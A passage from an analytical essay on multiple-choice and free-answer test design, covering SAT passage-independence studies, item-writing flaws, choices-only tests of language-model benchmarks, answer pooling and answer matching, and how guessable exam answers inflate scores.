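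Katz and colleagues also found that students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and that questions that were hard with a passage tended to be hard without it. They concluded that the task substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

The College Board revised the exam in 1994. A 1999 follow-up, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, repeated the comparison on two parallel forms of the new version. Again, students without passages did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their verbal scores. The researchers judged more than 60 percent of the items flawed.

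Freedle and Kostin (1994) had meanwhile defended the test in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* They reasoned that if students were ignoring the passages, features of the passages shouldn't predict which questions students find hard. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a rejoinder from Katz's side, Freedle and Kostin used 65 variables to predict difficulty, 46 describing the passages and 19 describing the questions. The passage variables accounted for a substantial part of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question variables accounted for little.

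Freedle and Kostin later got a similar result for the short talks in TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, they analyzed 337 listening items and found that features of the talks, and of how the talks related to the questions, explained at least a third of the variation in difficulty, while features of the items alone explained very little.

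This is good evidence that people use a passage when they have one, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Katz and colleagues had shown what people can do without one. A passage's features can also affect the questions. A dense passage about an abstract subject is likely to produce dense, abstract questions, which would be harder even for someone who never saw the passage. In the SAT analysis, the passage side also had more than twice as many variables in which a pattern could appear.

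In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions of the kind planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, and then used a questionnaire to ask how they had chosen their answers. Students most often mentioned choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the main theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. These strategies were also the most likely to produce right answers. Looking for faults in the options worked less well.

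Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that researchers compared the 350 students in this group, who did not see the passages, with 10,000 others who did. Students with the passages did better, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. That advantage is surprisingly small, given that only the passages contain the answers. It probably understates how much the passages helped, because the 350 were stronger readers than most.

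Working out what an unseen text says from five questions about it is hard. The solver has to notice what the questions presuppose, form a theory of the text and test each option against it. Powers later called this an "unconventional verbal reasoning task" in the title of a 1995 report. So the students who did well were reasoning, probably in some of the ways that good readers do.

Freedle and Kostin made this their main defense in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996). They showed that students without a passage answered a larger share of its questions correctly when they could see more of them. With more questions, success without the passage also better predicted success with it. They explained that students search for a unifying theme with or without the passage, and concluded that the test was probably valid.

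Whether this makes the test valid depends on what the score is supposed to predict. A university that wants students who reason well with words loses little if some of them answered by reasoning about the questions instead of the passage. But the same score would mislead an employer who needs someone to read an unfamiliar contract and report what is in it.

The finding about the number of questions also suggests that, if the leak comes from pooling information across a set, asking fewer questions about each passage should reduce it, even without rewording any item. It is also possible to write questions that don't leak. For *PoTeC*, a German collection of eye-tracking recordings of people reading, researchers gave the comprehension questions to people who hadn't seen the texts, and accuracy was close to the 25 percent expected from chance, for graduates and others alike. Testers now run a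 similar check on language models by hiding the stem and showing only the options.

### The rules for item writers

Exam-writing guides had warned against cues for decades before *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) brought the advice together in 31 guidelines, based on checking the recommendations of 27 textbooks against the results of 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. Haladyna and Downing had drawn up an earlier list in 1989 from 46 textbooks.

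One guideline is to avoid giving clues to the right answer. An online summary, *Haladyna (2002)*, lists six kinds of clue: words such as "always" and "never"; options that sound like words in the stem; grammatical mismatches; a conspicuous correct option; pairs or triplets of options that point to the correct one; and absurd distractors. Writers should also keep the options about equal in length, avoid "all of the above", and build distractors from mistakes that students make.

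Agreement among textbooks is weak evidence that a rule works, because textbook writers read one another. *Advances in Item Design*, an older article, complained that most knowledge of item writing came from personal experience or from mentors. Haladyna and colleagues included research findings partly to address this, but a rule can still be on their list mainly because textbooks agree on it.

The medical examiners' guide is more useful for learning how to apply the rules. Its main test is the *cover-the-options rule*, which requires that a knowledgeable person be able to answer the question with the options hidden. The seating item passes. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails because there is no question to answer until the options appear. The options for such an item end up being unrelated claims, with no common scale for comparing how true they are. In a well-made item,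 experts could rank all the options on one scale, such as from least to most likely diagnosis.

Following this rule removes several cues, because short options of the same kind leave little room for "always", a mismatch in grammar or an explanation that makes the key longer. But it doesn't prevent convergence, which is still present in the seating item even though that item follows the rule.

The guide also recommends against true/false items, and the Board has stopped using them. Reviewers often disagreed with the writer about whether a statement was true, and sometimes changed the key. Writers who tried to remove every ambiguity ended up testing isolated facts instead of what they had intended to test.

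### Flaws that confuse

The guide separates flaws that help testwise examinees from flaws that cause *irrelevant difficulty*. These correspond to the two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance that Messick described. Flaws of the second kind include options so long that the item tests reading speed, and numerical options that mix ranges with single values. Words like "usually" also add difficulty because even experts disagree about how often that is. "None of the above" can be hardest on those who know the most. If the intended answer is good but imperfect, an expert can often think of a better one that isn't listed, and then has to decide whether the examiner thought of it too.

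Downing (2005), in *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students*, measured how item-writing flaws affected real exams. Three raters, who didn't know how students had performed, reviewed four basic-science exams for first- and second-year medical students and marked each item as standard or flawed. Between 36 and 65 percent of the items on each exam were flawed. Flawed items were up to 15 percentage points harder than standard items on the same material, and they were not easier overall on any of the four exams. Across the exams, 646 students passed on the standard items and 575 on the flawed ones. On one exam, the pass rates differed by 35 percentage points.

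So the usual effect of bad writing on these exams was to fail students who should have passed. Some items may still have given away their answers, because Downing's comparison combines that kind of flaw with flaws that confuse students, and several confusing items can mask the effect of one that gives away its answer. The flaws also had little effect on the exams' reliability, the usual statistic for how consistently a test ranks people. A test can rank people consistently by something other than what it is meant to measure, and an examiner who looks only at reliability won't detect this.

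Moore's *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of flaw. He ran a program that detects 19 types of flaw on 1,230 multiple-choice items: 653 from the US medical licensing exam, 365 from an online mathematics course for Chinese third-graders, and 212 from a university course on databases. Before looking at the results, he classed five types of flaw as cues, six as confusing, and eight as format changes whose effect had no clear direction. He expected people to answer items with cues faster and confusing items more slowly.

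The results supported the second prediction but not the first. Test-takers spent 14 percent longer on confusing items in the medical exam, 19 percent longer in the database course and 29 percent longer in mathematics, after adjusting for item length and number of options. Cues made no significant difference to response time in any of the three sets, and if anything, items with cues took slightly longer.

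Moore advises fixing confusing items first, which makes sense if the aim is to save students' time. Cues may still be harmful, though. Spotting a cue takes time too, and a cue may turn a wrong answer into a right one without making the student any faster. The program also detects patterns, such as a word that appears in both the stem and the key, without testing whether anyone could use them.

Moore's results for difficulty are less clear than those for time. Earlier studies had often found no link between flaws and difficulty, and Moore suspected that the effects of cues and of confusion had canceled out. If so, separating them should have revealed both, but neither kind of flaw had a significant overall effect on difficulty in the medical or the mathematics items. In the medical exam, confusing flaws were associated with slower answers, and slower answers with harder items, yet the confusing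 items weren't harder overall. This fits poorly with Downing's finding, though the licensing exam had very few confusing items to judge from.

The program flagged a possible cue in 30 percent of the licensing exam's items and a confusing flaw in fewer than 5 percent. Reviewers catch confusing flaws more easily, perhaps because they experience the confusion themselves. An expert reviewer who already knows the answer doesn't need a cue and can easily overlook one.

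A cue's effect is also hard to detect in the average score of qualified candidates. Suppose 80 percent of candidates know the answer to an item and the rest guess among four options. Then 85 percent will get it right. If a cue raises the guessers' chance of success from 25 to 40 percent, an increase of more than half, the total rises only to 88 percent, a difference that ordinary variation between items would easily hide.

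## Answer options that let a model choose without the question

The students in the SAT experiments had the questions but not the passages. Language models can often pick the key from the options alone. Testers check for this with a *choices-only test*, which gives the model the options without the stem. If the model still picks the key more often than it would by chance, the options must contain information about which of them is right.

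### How the test works

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the test on 11,990 four-option items that Ukraine's commission for selecting judges had published with their correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was shown the options, told only that they belonged to a hidden legal question, and asked to reply with one letter. Each item was tested eight times, with the options in a random order each time. Blind guessing would be expected to find the correct answer at least five times out of eight on only 2.7 percent of items. Haiku chose correctly in 38.3 percent of all attempts, compared with 25 percent expected from blind guessing. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while blind guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one.

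A raw score can mislead because many models favor certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2 percent on part of the bank, high enough to suggest a slight leak, but it answered A 92 percent of the time, and A was the key in 29 percent of the items. Subtracting the score expected from that habit alone leaves half a percentage point.

A cleaner method is to put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the options' content, its success rate with the correct answer at A is how often it picks A, and likewise for B, C and D. The four rates then add up to 100 percent and average 25 percent, however strongly the model favors some positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12 percent of the time with the correct answer at A and 65 percent of the time with it at D, so position strongly affected its choices. But it averaged about 36 percent,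 so it was also using the options' content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged 50 percent.

If one model scores at chance when it sees only the answer options, another may still be able to pick the right answers from them. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku had solved at least five times out of eight, and Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the 8,128 that remained. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3 percent. Fourteen of the eighteen other models that Ovcharov tried scored within about three points of what they would get from their habit of favoring certain answer positions, so a designer who had checked the items with any of those fourteen would have missed the shortcut.

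A score above chance is harder to interpret because the model may have memorized the items, which had been public since 2024. Ovcharov tested for this by hiding one distractor and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 percent of cases, but it identified the key no more often for those items than for the rest. Memorization is therefore probably not the main explanation, though Ovcharov had no equally strong model from before 2024 for comparison.

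### What the options reveal

Sometimes the key is the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes an item with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. This was the correct answer, although the question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle and got the item wrong. This cue is the reverse of convergence, where the key resembles the other options, so a solver has to know which pattern a test's writers tend to produce.

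Writers also leave statistical traces because they write keys and distractors differently. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the key was the single longest option in over 55 percent of the items. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in distractors, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in keys. Lengthening 136 distractors reduced the share of items with the longest option as the key to 43.2 percent. Picking the longest option would still beat blind guessing among four options, which succeeds 25 percent of the time, although, as the paper argues, it would now fail more often than it succeeds.

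Distractors written by language models have recognizable patterns of their own. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from different models resemble one another and generally differ from those that people write. If a person wrote the key and a model wrote the distractors, a solver may be able to find the key by looking for the option with a different author. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that teachers who tried out model-written questions in data-science courses found a more obvious pattern in some items, where every distractor contained a negation and the key did not.

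A solver who knows the subject can also eliminate implausible options. One of the Ukrainian items asks what a child under 14 may legally do without an adult. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions" and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone familiar with the civil code will recognize "minor" as the legal phrase. The models that did well on this exam must have been judging which option sounded like real law, because simpler methods were little help. Always choosing the option with the most words would score 30 percent. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the wording of each option and found exactly one of the four in only a fifth of the items, so looking for the option that quotes a statute would not have been enough.

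Finally, a solver can infer the missing question from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models only the options of 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, and every model beat blind guessing. GPT-5 did best, with 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but such cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Other explanations recalled facts, rejected false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83 percent of the time when the model picked the key, and 9 percent of the time when it picked a distractor.

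Balepur and colleagues treat these results as soft evidence because a model's written explanation may not describe what it did. Later work on medical exams supports the idea that answer options can reveal the question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found that the best of 12 models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from their options. They took this as a sign that a model had seen the question in training, but acknowledged that distinctive options would also let it infer an unseen question.

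### What a trained classifier can extract

Asking a model to choose from the options alone tests only the cues it can use without training for that task. To measure how much the options give away, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on part of each benchmark and tested it on items it hadn't seen. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, it got 51 percent right without seeing either the image or the question.

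| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Trained on options only | Share solved from the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

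The last column, calculated with the guessing formula, shows the share of items the classifier must have solved from the options if it guessed blindly on the rest.

Two of these benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. The revised TruthfulQA has only two options per question, a change made after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, on which untrained models could score up to 70 percent without the question. Untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag, but the trained classifier scored 93 percent on it, compared with 87 percent on HellaSwag.

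The classifier's scores don't predict how much a model will infer from the options when it takes the test normally, because the classifier learned one benchmark's patterns from many training examples. Given only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 41 percent with that training and 23 percent without it.

MMLU-Pro also shows why adding options doesn't remove the problem. It used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors for MMLU questions, increasing the number of options from four to ten. The expected score from blind guessing fell from 25 to 10 percent, but the classifier's score rose slightly. Each added distractor makes a lucky guess less likely, but it also gives the solver another example of how the writer produces wrong answers. If six of the ten options share a style, a solver who notices it can discard all six.

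Adding answer options does more to prevent models from answering without the question if they haven't been trained to reason step by step. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) adjusted for the number of options and found that most models gained less from seeing MMLU-Pro options without the question than from seeing MMLU options without the question. But two models gained more, and models trained to reason step by step still gained more from the MMLU-Pro options than other models did.

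### Telling a shortcut from a sound inference

Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One solver picks the can because soda is the only drink. Another notices that the other three are hard to dispose of, infers that the question is about recycling, and picks the can. Both pass the choices-only test, but only the second needed to know anything about waste.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a toolkit that separates the two. Three strong models each pick an answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and another model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The toolkit flags a shortcut only if most of the models chose the correct answer and the guessed question was wrong. On 271 human-labeled items, the best judge agreed with the labels 82 percent of the time.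 Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was a moderate 0.61.

This distinction greatly changes the results for some of the 12 audited benchmarks. The models found the key from the options alone in 83 percent of TruthfulQA items, but BenchMarker flagged only 6 percent after the question check. It flagged 12 percent of MMLU items and 31 percent of HellaSwag items. MMLU-Pro has more options per item than MMLU, but BenchMarker flagged the same 12 percent. Other faults became more common in MMLU-Pro. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7 to 17 percent, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 percent. In one item with two correct options, the key to a question about the change in an element's atomic number is "zero", and an added distractor reads "does not change".

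The check can be wrong in both directions. If a model has memorized an item, it will guess the question correctly and be classified as reasoning soundly. A model that uses subject knowledge to reject three options as false, without settling on a question, will be classified as taking a shortcut. Whether inferring the question is harmless also depends on what the score should predict, as it did with the SAT.

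The flagged items had surprisingly little effect on results. Ten models averaged 77 percent accuracy both on items with shortcuts and on items without them, and removing the flagged items didn't change the models' ranking. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved models by up to two places.

### Whether models use the options when they can read the question

That result fits the main objection to choices-only tests, which is that a model that can find the correct answer from the options alone may still work from the question when it has one.

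Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested the objection with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have opposite answers. For example, "What measures temperature?" and "What measures air pressure?" could both offer a thermometer and a barometer. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times, so it gets exactly half the items right. They assembled 820 such items, known as a *contrast set*, from six benchmarks of commonsense and elementary science questions and gave them to 12 models. The models ranked almost the same as on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. They concluded that none of the models got its rank by using the options alone.

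The conclusion is limited because the options could raise every model's score by about the same amount, which would make all the scores too high without changing the ranking. The 12 models, such as Llama 2 and early versions of Mistral, also date from before companies trained models to reason at length.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown tested 27 newer models on 15 benchmarks. Each model answered the same questions with and without options, reasoning step by step both times. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice score with the score the guessing formula predicts for a model that guesses blindly on every question it can't answer without options. Any gain beyond that prediction must come from the options.

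Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and nearly all the models beat the prediction. Only about a quarter of the reasoning models' extra right answers came from working out an answer and then choosing the closest option. When models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose immediately, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their scores without options. So models seem to use the options when they can see them while reasoning.

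Part of that gap could come from the grading, because Raman and colleagues used code to compare free answers with the key, and code can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. But when Nananukul and Kejriwal had a language model do the comparison, removing the options from 2,576 medical questions still lowered the average score of 12 models from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. The solver can also learn from the options what kind of answer the examiner wants. A question about the next step in treatment may have several defensible answers until four options narrow the choice, so some of the lost points are unrelated to shortcuts.

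*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping all the options and adding more. In its method, *answer pooling*, the tester merges the 20 options from, say, five questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it, but one that had been eliminating three weak distractors must now also rule out the correct answers to the other questions, which are plausible statements about the same passage. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting drop in accuracy the *elimination credit*.

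On QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, the strongest of 11 models lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24. The strongest model lost only 1 point on MMLU-Pro but 7.5 on GPQA. The length of the answer list doesn't explain these losses. When the researchers filled the list with unrelated answers instead, every model scored at least as well on QuALITY as in the ordinary format.

The strongest models can get the most from bare options, as Ovcharov found, but they seem to have the least need to eliminate wrong options, because they usually know the answer. This can be consistent with the large gaps that Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown found. A pooled list still contains the right answer, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. The models in the pooling study also did little or no step-by-step reasoning, while Raman and colleagues saw the options matter most when models reasoned step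 by step.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that can interpret images tend to prefer longer options even when they are given the question and the image. This preference often outweighed the image content when the options differed only subtly. Such cues may therefore matter most on items that are hard for a model, which are also the items that distinguish good models from better ones.

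### Repairing the options

Better distractors are the obvious repair, but it is hard to know when they are good enough. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 of the Ukrainian items with the correct answers to other items, so that every option stated real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, well below the 25 percent expected by chance. A solver who avoided the model's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 83.2 / 3 = 28 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Ovcharov therefore overstates the danger in calling the new set just as exploitable because a solver could do the opposite of what the model does. The replacement looks like an improvement, although a solver might gain more if the model's ranking of the other three options were also informative.

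Having a model write the distractors is riskier. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote new ones for 113 items, it scored 38.1 percent without the question, compared with 27.4 percent on the human-written originals. The sample is too small to be sure, but it is easy to follow Ovcharov's advice not to let a model write distractors for a test that it or a related model will take.

Some items have options that give no clue to the answer because they have no content of their own. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law-exam questions, the stem lists numbered statements and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent when shown only the options, slightly below chance. The statements can still allow shortcuts, although Ovcharov considers this format immune. A solver can reject any statement that contains "always", for example, and a choices-only test won't detect this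 because it omits the stem. A designer who uses this format should therefore also test the statements without the question.

Pooling requires no new writing and no model to grade the answers. It is only practical when a benchmark has several questions on the same text or topic, and someone has to check that each question has only one correct answer in the pool. The tester can also delete some of the correct answers from the pool, in which case a careful model should say that those questions have no answer. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights answered at least 87 percent of those questions anyway.

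### Dropping the options

The most thorough fix is to remove the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model, given the correct answer, judges whether the two mean the same thing. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam already use this method, called *answer matching*. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues used Scott's pi, another measure of agreement that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, to measure how well answer matching works. On competition mathematics, where software can reliably determine whether an answer is right, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice grading of the same questions reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that couldn't produce the answer. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 as a matcher with access to the key, but only 0.72 when it had to judge answers without it.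 On questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

Other researchers have found similar agreement on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a grading model and two people marked 400 of them. Kappa was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. Longer or looser answers are harder to grade. When a model graded answers to legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), it agreed with people in 88.3 percent of cases. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that people accepted and the model rejected, often because they were correct but not specific enough. These rejections make scores too low, but they don't reward shortcuts.

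Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models with both multiple choice and answer matching, and found that answer matching cost no more, and sometimes less. Models write more when they have options, because they often solve the problem first, find that their answer isn't listed, and then go through the options one by one. Matching adds only a little to the cost of generating the answers.

The larger problem is that conversion loses many questions. More than half the questions Chandak and colleagues examined were too vague without their options or had more than one right answer. The remaining questions were disproportionately from science and mathematics, so a converted benchmark no longer covers the same subjects as the original. Designers can avoid this loss by writing questions that are complete without options, as the medical examiners' cover-the-options rule requires, or by listing every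 acceptable answer in the key.

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers given at once. This matters more once companies optimize their models for such tests. A scoring rule that accepts only one final answer would rule out multiple answers, though not vague ones. Some answers are also hard to match. If a question asks for a network with a certain property, checking the property may be easy, but deciding whether two differently drawn networks are the same can be very hard. The scoring rule should then test the property instead of comparing the answer with a key.

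## Final answers that can be guessed

Removing an item's answer options removes the cues they contained, but the solver still has expectations about the answer. For example, someone asked for the smallest number of colors needed to color a map expects a small whole number. Such expectations come from other exam questions and from a sense of what examiners like to ask, and can be accurate enough to earn marks.

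Answers to advanced problems can be easier to guess than answers to grade-school word problems, because mathematicians and physicists like results that come out clean. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 right answers that LaMDA, an early Google model, gave to grade-school word problems, and found that only one was right by chance. The paper's explanation was that a solver without multiple-choice options is unlikely to hit the right answer by coincidence. That is plausible for word problems, whose answers depend on the numbers in the story.

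### The guess rate of a free answer

Suppose that a solver who hasn't done the intended reasoning thinks the answer to an item is 1 with a probability of 40 percent, 2 with 25 percent, 0 with 15 percent, and something else with the remaining 20 percent. If these expectations are accurate, the best guess is 1, and it succeeds 40 percent of the time. The guess rate of a free-answer item is therefore the probability of its most expected answer:

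g = p₁.

A solver who may give k different answers should work down the list from the most expected, so the guess rate becomes

g(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

In the example, three guesses succeed 80 percent of the time.

"Accurate" here means that each answer turns up as often as the solver expects across many items that look alike to the solver. Accurate expectations can still favor the wrong answer on a single item, so a designer can defeat guessers by choosing a problem whose answer is 7 when similar problems usually have the answer 1. This stops working if designers do it so often that solvers learn to expect unusual answers.

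A close answer earns nothing when the scoring rule requires an exact match. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) makes this point about a test in which a model must report an exact count. If the model can estimate only the rough size of the count, its chance of guessing correctly is at most the probability of the most likely value. If the scoring rule allows a margin of error, as rules for physics items often do, that chance is instead the total probability of all values in the accepted range, so a wide margin gives marks for a decent estimate.

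### More than one attempt

Testers often let a model try each item many times. If they average the results, or submit only the model's most common answer, the model still gets one guess per item. In *best-of-k scoring*, they count an item as solved if any of k attempts is right. The resulting score is known as *pass@k* or *coverage*, and it can reward luck heavily. If each attempt is an independent guess with probability q of hitting the key, the chance of at least one hit is

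1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 5 percent and 20 attempts, this is 64 percent.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a pass@k score guessing could explain. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and listed the most common answers to its training problems, beginning with 2, 1, 3, 6, 5 and 4. They submitted the same list of guesses for every test problem, without using the problem itself. With 1,000 guesses per problem, the list included the right answer for 73 percent of the test problems.

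Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, reached 97 percent with 1,000 attempts, compared with 73 percent for the list. By the formula for correcting a score for guessing, the model solved (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 89 percent, of what the list would have missed. Most of that gain took very few attempts, since ten answers from the model plus 990 from the list reached 91 percent.

Every model in the weaker Pythia family, a set of small research models, scored below the list, even though their scores rose considerably with more attempts. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, and 5 happened to be the correct answer.

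When stronger models get easier problems right, their solutions are usually sound. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers hand-graded solutions in which a smaller Llama model had reached the right answer to a grade-school problem, and found over 90 percent of them sound.

Factual questions can be just as open to repeated guessing. Yona and colleagues tried the same method on questions about people, places and works, guessing the common answers for each type. With enough guesses, this method outperformed all four models they tested. For one type, the training set contained only 52 different answers. They also give the example of asking which land mammal has the longest tail. Few people would guess the giraffe first, but anyone allowed to list every land mammal they know will eventually name it.

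Most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears when a model must settle on one answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzes 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. The right answer appeared at least once for nearly 90% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only about 45%. In the problems that make up the difference, some right answers are lucky guesses and others come from sound arguments that the model finds only occasionally, and best-of-k scoring credits both.

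*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians produced 100 research-level questions at a workshop in Leipzig. The organizers' rule was that a reader who made several guesses without working out any details should have no realistic chance of answering correctly. This was sometimes hard to achieve because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

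Three models then tried every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15 percent of its attempts but solved 44 questions at least once, 19 of them in no more than three attempts. In September, newer models got one attempt per question, and all of them failed the same four questions. Weaker models had earlier solved two of those four when given 20 attempts. Stump and colleagues conclude that one attempt by a strong model doesn't replace many attempts by weaker ones. They may be right, but lucky guesses would produce the same pattern.

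### Answers that solvers expect

A yes-or-no question has a guess rate of at least 50 percent, and often higher because examiners prefer surprising cases. For example, a solver asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing may guess that they can't, because the problem would be less interesting if they could. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of research-level physics problems that avoid yes-or-no questions where possible. When a problem needs one, it includes several related questions and gives credit only if every answer is right. Blind guessing on five such questions succeeds once in 32 times, but one good hunch may answer several of them because they are related.

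Zero and one are common answers to questions that began as proofs. *RIMO* (2025) turned olympiad problems into questions with whole-number answers. It suggests turning a proof that several circles meet at one point into the question "how many common points do the circumcircles have". A solver can answer 1 without drawing anything, because three circles drawn at random have no point in common and nobody would set a problem about that. Other small whole numbers are nearly as predictable when the question asks for a number of colors, moves or dimensions.

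A number in the stem may reappear in the answer, either unchanged or after a simple operation such as halving. Consider the question "What is the largest number of whole numbers you can choose from 1 to 2026 so that none of them divides another?" The 1,013 numbers from 1014 to 2026 work, because doubling any of them gives more than 2026. Since 1,013 is also half of 2026, it is an obvious guess. The guess is correct, but proving that no larger choice works requires noticing that every number in the range is an odd number multiplied by a power of two. If two chosen numbers share the same odd part, one divides the other, so you can choose at most one number for each of the 1,013 odd numbers in the range. vEnhance (2024), who has marked IMO solutions, observes in the blog post *FrontierMath* that when olympiad problems have answers at all, the answers are typically easy to guess and hard to prove.

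Symmetry can make an exact answer easy to guess. The integral of 1 / (1 + (tan x)^√2) from 0 to π/2 looks hard, but the function falls from 1 to 0 over the interval, so a natural guess is half the interval's length, π/4, which is the exact answer. The intended solution replaces x by π/2 − x and adds the two integrals. A designer could change the upper limit to π/3 to make the guess wrong, but then the intended solution would no longer work either.

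For inequalities, the easiest guess is the value when all the variables are equal. A solver who has to minimize

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b)

for positive a, b and c can set them all to 1 and get 3/2, which is correct. This guess fails on a different problem, which asks for the largest value of a²b + b²c + c²a when a, b and c are at least zero and add up to 3. Equal values give 3, but the maximum is 4, when a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. A designer who wants to test the proof of a bound should look for problems like that one.

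In physics, units can determine most of an answer. The time a pendulum takes to complete a small swing could depend on its length, its mass and the strength of gravity. The only combination of these with units of time is the square root of the ratio of length to gravitational acceleration, so making the pendulum four times as long must double the time. This is a fair solution if reasoning about units is part of what the item is meant to test, but a solver can reach it without knowing any mechanics.

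Zhu and colleagues warn that elegant physics results often take values such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the details of the system. Some quantities are the same for many materials with different microscopic structures, so a model can give the right value for a material without analyzing it correctly. CritPt therefore asks for at least one quantity that depends on the details, usually as a decimal with several places, a large whole number or a complicated expression. It also uses quantities for which wrong reasoning would give a different value.

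The requested format may narrow the possible answers further. If a geometry item reads "The area is *n*√3. Find *n*", the √3 suggests that the figure contains 60-degree angles, and the solver can start guessing simple values of *n*.

### Nominal and effective answer space

An item's *nominal answer space* is the number of answers its format allows, which is 1,000 for AIME. Its *effective answer space* is 1/g, where g is the guess rate. This is the number of equally likely options that would give a random guess the same chance of being correct. An item with a guess rate of 20 percent has an effective answer space of 5, no matter how many answers the format allows.

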